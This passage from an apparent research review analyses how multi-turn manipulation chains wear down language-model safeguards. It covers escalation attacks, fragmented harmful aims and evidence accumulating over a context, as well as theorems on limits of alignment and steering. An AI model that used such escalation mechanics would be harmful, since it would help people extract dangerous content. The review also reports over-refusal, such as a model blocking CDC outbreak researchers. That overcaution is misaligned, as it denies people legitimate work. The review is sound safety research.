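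*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks for testing models, limits the advantage of repetition by allowing one attempt at each harmful aim, whether that attempt is a single message or a whole conversation. Conversations still succeeded more often, but the single messages came from a separate method of writing attacks, so the comparison also reflects how good that method was.

### Split-up information and long contexts

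Safety training may fail on a chain because the harmful request never appears in one piece. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models with harmful aims that they had to reconstruct from fragments. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, always responded safely when they only had to retrieve the aim from the text, but they missed some aims that they had to infer. This happened even though the training had raised refusals on harmless prompts from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

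This kind of failure happens because the model doesn't recognise what the text means as a whole. Consistency with earlier replies plays no part in it. Making a model pay less attention to the conversation could make the problem worse.

A long context might also weaken safety regardless of what it contains. Researchers can test this by putting long but unpersuasive text before a request. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of AI agents with long contexts, used random tokens, unrelated prose, encyclopedia text on the subject of the task, and a series of other tasks. If only length mattered, all four would have the same effect.

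In ordinary tasks, the content of a model's earlier replies can make its later answers worse in ways that length doesn't explain. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models problems in mathematics, coding, summarising and other areas, with the details spread over several user messages. They then replayed the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model generate its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale.

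Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the context. To check whether this affected scores, Li and colleagues repeated the word in 264 of the conversations until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and by 0.068 with the long ones, so the shorter context does not explain the improvement.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it got all the details at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final answer, but most replacements changed nothing. They tested about six replies in each conversation, so some of the improvements could be luck, just as ten attempts at a harmful request are more likely to succeed than one. If the pattern is real, removing a few particular replies could help more than forgetting the whole conversation.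 None of the tasks involved harmful requests, so it is unknown whether this applies to safety.

### Activations during a chain

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied two versions of Llama-3-8B during Crescendo attacks to find out whether the models' internal representation of a harmful answer differs when the answer comes at the end of a conversation. One version had standard safety training, and the other had circuit breakers, an extra defence that disrupts activations associated with harmful text.

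The researchers collected harmful and harmless exchanges, each with one request and one reply, and recorded the models' activations for every token of the replies. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the two groups using only these activations, and it was over 99% accurate on examples it had not seen. Then they took the final harmful reply from each of five successful attacks and had the models read it with different amounts of the preceding conversation. Each reply's wording stayed the same, so any change in its activations came from the context.

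Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the classifier labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful when the context included more of the conversation. The largest drop usually came from adding the second most recent exchange. The classifier labelled many more tokens as harmful when a direct harmful request replaced the conversation. The researchers suggest that each step of a chain keeps the model's activations in a region associated with harmless text, so nothing triggers a refusal, and that by the last step the context contains everything the model needs for a harmful answer.

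This account of escalation is plausible, but it rests on five hand-made attacks of one type. The researchers also point out that the classifier might be detecting some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. A classifier trained without long conversations could label the end of one harmless merely because it differs from the training data.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) give some support to that concern in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They tested three small models from different companies against Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks. They averaged the activations for harmful conversations and for benign ones, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and measured how well position along that direction separated the two kinds of conversation. The separation generally improved as the attack progressed. It was strongest when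 the model had the full conversation and weaker without the history.

The two studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a classifier trained on single exchanges to the model's final reply. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, and got their best results from directions calculated on multi-turn conversations. A detector trained on single exchanges could therefore miss clear signs of a chain in the model's activations.

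Husieva and Alvarez also found that the direction for harmfulness had little in common with the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones, so a model might represent a conversation as harmful and still not refuse. They note that later messages in an attack may simply be more explicit, which would make them easier to separate. Their study, like the earlier one, doesn't show that any activation pattern causes a model to comply.

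### Evidence for self-consistency

If chains work because the model treats its earlier replies as commitments, they should work less well when those replies aren't labeled as its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by putting the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the labels. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. This suggests that the models responded to the content of the text, regardless of whether they had written it.

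The researchers also blocked the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies while leaving the user's messages in place. In some attacks, many more tokens then counted as harmful, so the earlier replies had been making the final one look benign. In others, the block made little difference, and the user's messages seem to have been mainly responsible for that effect.

Other evidence confirms that conversation history matters but doesn't show which part of it does. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models complied less often with the same final request when researchers cut or reordered the earlier turns or inserted a refusal.

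An informal experiment on eight models found that earlier compliance had almost no effect on a different kind of failure, making up facts. The models had a standing instruction to always answer, and the user asked about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country. The models declined to invent an answer 53.7% of the time when asked directly, and 54.3% of the time when they had first answered three real factual questions.

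With about 637 answers in each condition, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 5.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A more basic limitation is that the three earlier answers were true, so they set a precedent for answering questions but not for inventing facts. The instruction to answer may also have already caused most of the possible harm. The result is evidence against the idea that any "yes" makes the next one more likely, as is Jordan's finding that a harmless factual answer made models less willing to give an opinion. It is much weaker evidence about chains in which the earlier replies were themselves small concessions.

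### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the final request the same and changing what comes before it. They would take chains that had succeeded, write a final request for each that makes sense without the conversation, and sample the same number of answers for each version. Four comparisons would cover the main explanations.

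| Comparison | Explanation tested |
|---|---|
| The request asked once, or several times in new conversations | Repeated attempts |
| The request alone, or after an unrelated conversation as long as the chain | Context length |
| The same aim stated outright, or spread over several messages | Split-up information |
| The original chain, or the same text with the model's replies attributed to someone else | Self-consistency |

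The last comparison is the most important for coherence and the hardest to get right. Replacing the replies with neutral text, as Li, Li and colleagues did for ordinary tasks, would remove the precedent they set, but also the information in them. Without that information, the model might be unable to give a harmful answer even if it was willing to. Changing only the apparent author of the replies avoids this problem. Any fall in the rate of harmful answers would then measure the effect of the replies appearing to be the model's own.

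Attribution would not capture everything, because a model may continue a pattern in the text regardless of who wrote it, as the models in *Contextual Drag* did with other models' wrong solutions. Another version of the experiment could keep the information but change the style, or add a clear refusal near the end. The researchers would also need several kinds of harmful request and more than one judge, because Salmani and Lewis's figures depend heavily on Llama Guard.

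No existing study has measured what share of failures is due to self-consistency. So far, the content of the context seems to matter more than whether the model wrote part of it. The best evidence comes from only five attacks on a small model, so this conclusion could easily change. If it holds, self-consistency in the strict sense is probably a minor cause of failures, and the broader habit of fitting each reply to the whole context is a major one. That habit is harder to remove because ordinary conversation depends on it.

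### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to defeat them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly direct a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

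OpenAI did not say how often this happened or establish why. False context and deliberate escalation can't explain failures with users who aren't trying to manipulate the model, but several of the other explanations remain possible. A person in distress may return to the same subject many times, which gives the model many chances to fail. The context also fills with the person's despair and the model's sympathetic replies, and a response that fits this mood may not be safe.

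OpenAI has since reported improvements, all from its own tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company said the updated model was over 95% reliable even in longer, more difficult conversations.

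*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further training to help the model notice warning signs that emerge gradually. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remained.

OpenAI achieved this by training the model to make more use of the conversation. A request that seems ordinary by itself may mean something different after earlier signs of distress, and the model can respond to that difference only if it connects the request to those signs. Deleting the earlier turns would have removed any effect they had on the model's safety, but also the evidence that the person was at risk.

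## Whether theory sets a ceiling

Only a proof could establish a ceiling on how coherent a safe model can be. Researchers have proved several limits on how safe a language model can be, but none of these theorems is directly about coherence. Their implications for coherence depend on their assumptions and on whether real models satisfy them.

### A behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, then under certain conditions some text will bring it back. They treat a model as a probability distribution over text, and split it into a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

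P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

Here w is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything. The idea is that a model learns from many sources, some polite and some toxic, which can be sorted into two groups. To measure behaviour, the researchers suppose that every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and take the average score of the model's next sentence.

The split applies to whole passages, so the weights change as the model reads. By Bayes' rule, after a text s,

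odds of P₋ = w/(1 − w) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

In the refund example, P₊ would be a clerk who follows the rule and P₋ a clerk who ignores it. A transcript with three improper refunds is far more typical of the second clerk, so a model given that transcript will probably continue as the second clerk would.

Any distribution can be split in two, but the theorem needs a split with two properties. P₋ must stay bad after any preceding text, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. It must also stay distinguishable from P₊, which means that in text sampled from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average. A nat is the amount of evidence that multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

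The proof is short. A passage of k sentences written by P₋ favours P₋ by more than βk nats on average, so at least one such passage must exist. Reading it multiplies the odds of P₋ by more than e^(βk), which overcomes any starting odds if k is large enough. For any small number ε, there is a text that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

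Safety training gives limited protection because w appears inside a logarithm. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences to the text needed to elicit it, and having the model write 100 replies and keeping the best one adds 4.6/β. An opening instruction to behave well also helps, but the text needed to overcome it grows only in proportion to the instruction's length.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities with Llama 2 13B chat and a copy they fine-tuned to be disagreeable, which stood in for P₋. They estimated β at about 20 nats per sentence. In a related test, the chat model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. The copy is only a proxy, since nobody knows how to extract a model's real components, and being disagreeable is much milder than helping with a weapon. For a model without safety training, β was about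 a fifth as large. The researchers conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so in one respect easier to bring out.

Under the theorem, a model that has both properties and runs without outside help cannot be guaranteed safe against texts of every length. Removing the behaviour completely would avoid the problem, but this is probably unrealistic because language models normally give every possible text some probability. The researchers point out that limiting the length of the context could help. The theorem also does not cover systems in which a separate program checks replies before the user sees them. But the most useful assumption to question is that evidence for P₋ can grow without limit.

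### The same theorem in a conversation

For conversations, Wolf and colleagues add some conditions, including an upper limit, β′, on how strongly an average sentence from P₊ favours P₊. They then prove that a user can still bring out the bad behaviour through a series of messages of limited length. But the user has to write more in total than in a single prompt. Leaving out some smaller terms, the extra text is

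(β′/β) × the total length of the model's replies

In the Llama experiment, β′ was about 30 and β about 20, so the user would need an extra sentence and a half for every sentence the model wrote. The early replies probably come from P₊, and once in the context, they count as evidence for it. This formalizes the protection that Simhi and colleagues measured, where one refusal made another more likely.

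Bayes' rule applies in the same way when the model concedes. A reply more typical of P₋ becomes evidence for P₋, so the user has to supply less. The proof assumes that every reply is resistance, so it probably overstates how much text a user needs once the model has started to give way.

The theorem is compatible with the experiments described earlier in which conversations succeeded far more often than single prompts. Wolf and colleagues compare how much text is enough to guarantee a bad answer when the user knows exactly what to write. Real users have to find something that works, and a conversation lets them adapt.

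None of this implies a ceiling on coherence. The theorem describes what happens if a model lets evidence accumulate in a certain way, but it doesn't show whether a coherent model has to do that.

### An illustration with a cap

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the odds of a model answering a certain harmful question are one in a million at the start of a conversation. Each user turn then adds 2 nats of evidence in favour of answering, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The natural logarithm of the starting odds is −13.8, so after k turns the log odds are

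−13.8 + 2k

and they pass zero, which means even odds, at the seventh turn. In a second version of the model, the context can add no more than 5 nats on this one question.

| User turns | Chance of a harmful answer, no cap | Chance with a 5-nat cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| 6 | 14% | 0.015% |
| 7 | 55% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 90% | 0.015% |

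The odds never rise above about 1.5 in 10,000 with the cap, however long the conversation lasts. Without a cap, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer at the start would only delay even odds until the eleventh turn. If the safety limit is one harmful answer in a hundred conversations and the user asks the question once, the cap could be loosened to let the context add as much as 9.2 nats.

It is mathematically possible for a model to limit the influence of context on one harmful question and keep it on all others. Any chat model could be altered by changing only the probabilities of its replies to that question. It would converse exactly as before on every other subject, but no text could make it likely to answer the harmful question. At least one of the theorem's conditions must then be false for that behaviour. Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds if the evidence from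 each new sentence shrinks as the text gets longer, provided that the total has no upper limit, but a cap on the influence of context imposes such a limit.

In practice, the model would have to recognise the question however the user words it, even if the parts arrive in separate messages. That takes a good understanding of the conversation, so the context must keep its full influence on how the model interprets the question and lose influence only on whether the model answers. Letting all old turns fade would be simpler but much cruder. If each turn counted half as much whenever a new one arrived, the total could never exceed 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 nats, but everything else the user had said would fade too.

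A cap also does little harm only if context shouldn't change the answer. No conversation should persuade the refund bot to refund a two-year-old television with no proof of purchase. But if the customer finds a receipt that brings a purchase within the rule, the bot should approve the refund. The right answer to many sensitive questions similarly depends on the user's situation. A cap that worked in both directions would also prevent earlier signs of distress from making a model more careful. Limiting only the evidence that makes the model more willing to answer would be better, although a user with a legitimate reason would still find it harder to get help.

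Even if a cap of 1.5 in 10,000 held perfectly, a user who made a thousand independent attempts would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. A user might also get the same information from several questions, each too harmless to need a cap.

### How real models accumulate evidence

The illustration assumes that every turn adds the same amount of evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence builds up in real models. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the user asked whether the assistant would say a certain statement, and the assistant answered yes or no as someone with a particular personality would. The main test used five personas, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The researchers then asked a new question and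 recorded the probability the model assigned to the answer that fitted the persona, which they call the model's belief in the persona.

They also steered the model, which means adding a vector to its activations while it runs, in order to make the persona more or less likely. They fitted one formula to both kinds of influence:

log odds of the persona = b + g·Nʳ + a·m

Here b is the starting log odds, N is the number of earlier exchanges, and m is the strength of the steering. The value of a sets how much steering matters, and g sets how much context matters. Because r is below 1, each new exchange adds less than the one before. In this account, context adds evidence, while steering changes the starting odds.

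The formula predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B very well at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. Results for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B were about as good. The formula also gives the number of exchanges at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(b + a·m)/g]^(1/r)

Its predictions for this point correlated at 0.97 with the observed values for Llama-3.1-8B. The 70B model switched after only a few exchanges, so a more capable model may need less evidence.

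Evidence therefore adds up on a logarithmic scale, as in the illustration, but not at the constant rate used there. If the evidence after N turns were 2√N nats instead of 2N, the odds would become even at turn 48 rather than turn 7. But √N has no upper limit, so manipulation would still succeed in a long enough conversation. The relaxed version of the theorem about rare behaviours allows for this kind of slowing.

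The results also support the illustration's sudden jump in the chance of a harmful answer, from 0.3% after four turns to 90% after eight. A safety test that stopped after four turns would give little warning of this jump. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting these switching points could make models safer to control.

But these experiments can't show that harmful requests have no cap. The researchers chose behaviours they expected a model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so any cap had to be too high to prevent the change. Every example supported the same behaviour, and each answer was a single yes or no. The formula also describes averages over many contexts better than individual conversations. A model could accumulate evidence about a persona in this way and still refuse a dangerous request at the end of a long chain.

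### The cost of steering

If steering changes the starting odds, developers can steer a model towards safe behaviour to counteract a chain. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) prove one theorem about how much this improves safety and another about how much it reduces helpfulness.

For a given query, let B be the share of good answers minus the share of bad ones, and B₀ the same difference without steering. The theorem about safety is

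B(m) ≥ tanh(Δλm + arctanh B₀)

where m is again the steering strength, Δ measures how clearly the added vector separates good answers from bad ones in the model's last layer, and λ converts steering strength into a change in that layer. The proof assumes that a straight boundary can separate the representations of good and bad answers, and that the vector points across it.

The formula is simpler in log odds. Since arctanh B is half the log odds of a good answer, each unit of steering adds at least 2Δλ nats to those log odds. The researchers' fitted values of Δλ ranged from 0.5 to 3. If Δλ is 1, a steering strength of 2.5 adds at least 5 nats. In the illustration without a cap, 5 nats would delay even odds from the seventh turn to the tenth.

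So for any particular attack, some strength of steering is enough, which is the guarantee that Wolf and colleagues emphasise. But no fixed strength is enough for every attack if evidence can grow without limit. To keep up with longer chains, developers would have to steer harder, and the theorem about helpfulness suggests that this eventually ruins the model's other answers. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question without steering, then with steering

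P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·c(1 − ε)(1 + κ²m²/2)]

Here κ sets how fast the limit falls, and c, between 0 and 1, reflects how loose it is. The proof assumes that steering towards one behaviour affects answers to unrelated questions at random, raising some and lowering others. This assumption covers only the T most likely tokens, and ε is the total probability of the rest. The limit then holds with probability at least 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten tokens. As m grows, the limit falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m².

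Wolf and colleagues conclude that mild steering is worthwhile, because safety at first rises in proportion to m while helpfulness falls only with m². The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it gives only an upper limit on helpfulness, and the true value could be much lower. The limit is also too loose to prove that mild steering reduces helpfulness at all. With c at 0.5, the highest value they report, and plausible values for the other parameters (ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.5), the limit stays above P₀ until m reaches about 3.1.

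The better evidence for the tradeoff is experimental. The researchers steered Llama 2 13B and its chat version, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as international law and medical genetics. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, and the researchers judged the loss of accuracy not too great. Accuracy kept falling as they steered harder, roughly along the predicted curve.

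Under its assumptions, the theorem shows that steering a model ever harder on every query makes it less helpful. Developers can avoid this by steering only when a conversation looks dangerous. They can also train the model, which Wolf and colleagues note does not necessarily disturb unrelated answers in the same random way.

Also, the theorem limits helpfulness rather than coherence. Helpfulness here means the probability of answering one question correctly, and a wrong answer can still be coherent. Very strong steering probably does damage coherence. In the persona experiments, answers fell to chance when Bigelow and colleagues steered too hard, even with a long context. But this result covers only one way of changing a model, and other safeguards may not have the same effect.

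### Advice that anyone can use

A model might resist every attempt at persuasion and still help someone do harm, because it can't tell who is asking. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. When the user said they were the likely target and wanted to recognise such behaviour, it gave a list that could be used for either purpose.

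Mattsson and colleagues test whether the conflict is unavoidable by studying a game between a defender and an attacker, in which an AI gives public advice. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Each player's best strategy is usually to choose actions at random in certain proportions. Finding the best proportions in a large game can be too hard for the players, but the AI can do it for them.

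A small example shows why advice to the defender also helps the attacker. The defender can guard one of two doors, and loses 3 if the attacker enters through the first door while it is unguarded, 1 if through the second, and nothing if the attacker picks the guarded door. The AI advises guarding the first door three-quarters of the time. An attacker who hears this can work out that both doors give the same expected gain, 3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾, so the best attack sometimes uses each. The attacker should choose each door just often enough that the defender does equally well guarding either one. If q is the chance of attacking the first door, then 3q = 1 − q, so q is ¼.

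Anyone could solve this game without help, but the same steps work in large games. The researchers prove that finding the attacker's best strategy from nothing is as hard as any problem that computers can solve in a reasonable time (polynomial time). But an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy only has to solve a set of linear equations, which is probably an easier kind of problem. This holds for almost all games of this type.

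The main theorem follows from this. Suppose that the attacker can solve linear equations and is at least as good at computation as the defender. Then no AI can have all three of these properties:

- In every game, it tells the defender enough to find the best defence.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't find the best attack.
- It gives the same advice to everyone, because it doesn't know who is asking.

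If the AI meets the first and third conditions, the attacker can also work out the best defence, and from that the best attack. An AI can meet any two of the conditions, provided that the attacker couldn't find the best attack in every game without help. For example, an AI that gives no advice helps neither player.

This result is about information rather than coherence. The players ask once, so the AI has no earlier replies to be consistent with. A model would face the same problem whether or not it remembered earlier turns. The theorem limits U, the share of harmless requests that a system answers usefully, but does not directly limit C, the coherence score.

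Even the limit on usefulness is narrow, because the theorem requires the best possible help in every game. Mattsson and colleagues show that partial help can sometimes favour the defender. One of their games has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation guarantees a win for the defender in two of them and for the attacker in the other two. If the AI tells everyone everything, each side wins half the time. If it identifies the situation only when that helps the defender, and otherwise gives the same uninformative message, the defender's average result rises from ½ to ¾. So a model that chooses what to reveal can do better than one that must either answer fully or refuse, at least if it knows which facts favour which side.

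The assumption that the AI doesn't know who is asking is also open to doubt. Developers can vet users, and some already restrict their most capable models to approved organisations. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI could also learn about a user during the conversation by asking questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer. But an attacker could invent the answers, or cooperate for several turns to obtain valuable advice later. In their view, the benefit depends on what the AI can verify and how hard it is to imitate a defender.

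In the illustration, 2 nats per turn measured how much the conversation made a harmful answer more likely as the next piece of text, not how much it should change the decision to answer. If attackers and honest users can tell the same story equally easily, the story is no evidence of which of them is speaking and should get a weight of 0 nats. If the model ignores it on a dangerous question, the only loss is that it can't help honest users who can't prove what they say. Verified information deserves more weight, but a strict cap on all context would discard it.

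### Where a ceiling could come from

These theorems do not rule out a coherent model that no chain can break, but they also suggest a possible limit. Some harmless conversations may look exactly like manipulation chains, and a system that has only the text must treat the two alike.

Suppose that 2% of harmless conversations reach such a point, that attackers can always produce the same kinds of conversation, and that an answer useful to an honest user would be harmful in an attacker's hands. If the system may give harmful answers in at most 1% of attacks, it can answer at most 1% of requests at that point, whoever makes them. It must therefore refuse nearly all of the honest users in that 2%, so its usefulness can't exceed about 98%. More training wouldn't change this limit, but checking users' identities could.

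The effect on coherence would be smaller. Like the refund bot, the system would lose only self-consistency, and only in conversations where it had already agreed to something similar. It could avoid some of that loss by declining earlier.

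## How the gain in safety and the cost in helpfulness are measured

Only measurement can show whether real systems come near a limit like this one. A careless test can make a poor safeguard look good. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) points out that a model may give fewer harmful answers simply because it refuses more requests of all kinds. A fair test therefore runs the same model with and without the safeguard and reports four results together: the attack success rate, how often the model refuses harmless requests that look alarming, the quality of long harmless conversations, and how consistent the model stays with its earlier statements when those were right.

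The attack success rate should be the share of conversations that contain at least one harmful reply, because a user who wants dangerous information needs it only once. The share of replies that are harmful can be much lower. If attackers' conversations contain ten replies each and 2% of all replies are harmful, as many as 20% of the conversations could contain a harmful reply. The result also depends on how many turns the attacker had and how often they could start again.

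### Over-refusal

*XSTest* (2023) is a widely used set of 450 prompts, of which 250 are harmless but sound alarming and 200 are unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the two kinds come in contrasting pairs, so a model that reacts to the word "kill" will wrongly refuse a question about how to kill a computer process. *XSTest* sorted replies by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Any direct attempt at an answer counted as full compliance, even if the answer was wrong. A reply that suggested decorating a piñata instead of smashing it counted as a full refusal.

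XSTest therefore measures whether a model is willing to answer, and gives little information about whether the answer is useful. Studies also define refusal differently. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* required its judging model to count a polite explanation that redirects the user as a refusal, while Al Hasan and Biswas might count some such replies as safe compliance. This makes over-refusal rates hard to compare across studies.

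*OR-Bench* (2024) generates prompts automatically, in much larger numbers. One of its examples, taken from OpenAI, is a shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods in order to look out for them. Most people would want a model to answer, but a thief could make the same claim, so labeling the prompt "harmless" requires a judgment about how far to trust the user.

The choice of test can determine whether a safeguard appears to reduce helpfulness only slightly. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to Qwen3-8B's instructions reminding it not to answer questions that violate regulations. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 3.2% to 4.8% on XSTest, but from 15% to 41% on the hard portion of OR-Bench. The XSTest figures are also imprecise. The initial 3.2% represents eight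 refusals out of 250 prompts, so the true rate for similar prompts without the reminder could easily be anywhere from about 1.6% to 6.2%.

Neither set tests conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) partly fills this gap with a set of 580 single prompts and a companion set of multi-turn scenarios. For manipulation chains, the most useful test would be a suspicious-looking conversation followed by a plainly acceptable request, as in the example of the refund customer with the unused lamp. Researchers could then compare the model's answer with its answer when the same request opens a conversation.

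### The CDC case

Over-refusal can have serious consequences outside a benchmark. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to use information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This was probably the outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius, which Stobbe (2026) covered in May in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*.

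*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported the CDC case alongside tests in which Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. If both accounts are right, Claude obstructed people fighting a disease and still gave way to multi-turn manipulation. The accounts of the CDC case are brief and second-hand, so they are better evidence that safeguards can reduce helpfulness than of how much they reduce it. XSTest would give a blocked question from an outbreak team the same weight as a refusal to discuss Harry Potter's criminal history.

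Some losses in helpfulness don't show up as refusals. Anthropic expected its biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5 to block many legitimate questions and send them to a less capable model, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Another of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited help with developing advanced language models, was originally hidden from users. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised and decided to make it visible. A count of refusals would miss both safeguards, so tests need to check how useful the answers are, as the measure U does.

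A fall in false alarms can also be misleading, because it may partly reflect a change in what the developer permits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms from its newest cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. In biology, it may even be unclear whether a request should count as harmful. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, relays the company's point that work on vaccines often needs the same methods as work on dangerous pathogens.

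### Small error rates in long conversations

A safeguard that checks every turn is more likely to wrongly interrupt a long conversation than a short one. If it interrupts a share f of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the share of harmless n-turn conversations with at least one interruption is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for an attacker's repeated attempts. If f is 1%, about 26% of harmless 30-turn conversations are interrupted at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰).

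| Harmless turns interrupted | 10 turns | 30 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

To interrupt no more than 1% of harmless 30-turn conversations, the safeguard could make a mistake on only about one turn in 3,000.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses all afternoon may trigger the safeguard repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday never does. If 1% of turns are still interrupted, the share of conversations interrupted could range from 1%, if the safeguard interrupts every turn of a few conversations, to 30%, if it interrupts no conversation more than once. Clustering lowers this share but concentrates the interruptions on certain users, often those with a professional reason to discuss dangerous subjects.

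Short benchmarks can't detect error rates this small. A model that refused none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still have a true refusal rate of about 1.2% on prompts like them. Ordinary turns should cause fewer false alarms than prompts written to cause them, but researchers would have to run the safeguard on thousands of ordinary turns to find out how many fewer.

### Fluency and self-consistency

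Perplexity is a common measure of fluency. A language model reads a reply and assigns a probability to each token given the text before it. For a reply of n tokens after a history h,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(yᵢ | h, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

If every token has a probability of ¼, the perplexity is 4, as if each token were picked from four equally likely options. Gibberish usually has high perplexity, so a sharp rise is a warning sign that a safeguard may have damaged the text.

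A low perplexity score is much less informative, because a reply that repeats one phrase forever, a stock refusal and a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject are all highly predictable. Perplexity can even penalise good behaviour. After three improper refunds, a fourth may be the most probable continuation, so a reply that refuses it gets a worse score than one that grants it. This is another reason to measure coherence only on harmless conversations.

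A test of self-consistency should score cases like the e-reader assistant, which *MultiChallenge* covers, separately from cases like the refund bot. Suppose a model sticks to 95 of 100 correct statements and 90 of 100 wrong ones, and a safeguard cuts the second number to 30 without changing the first. The combined consistency score falls from 92.5% to 62.5%, even though the model has only improved.

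### Models that get lost without any safeguard

Ordinary conversations with language models already go wrong quite often. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed this by taking tasks normally given in one message and spreading the details over several. Another model played the user and revealed at most one detail per message. In one task, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

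The researchers prepared 600 such tasks of six kinds and ran each one ten times with 15 models. Together with the controls, this came to more than 200,000 conversations. In one control the model got the original instruction, and in the other it got all the separate details at once as a list, in case splitting the instruction had lost information. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | Details in one list | Details over several turns |
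|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were about 5% lower than the original with the list and 39% lower with the conversation. Two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. When the researchers varied the number of messages for two of the models, performance dropped with as few as two messages. They believe that models do even worse in real conversations, because the simulated users always supplied everything the model needed.

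Most of the loss in conversation came from unreliability. Laban and colleagues compared each model's best runs on a task (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). The best runs were only 16% worse in conversation, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. Removing randomness from how models pick tokens made single-message answers far more consistent but hardly helped in conversation.

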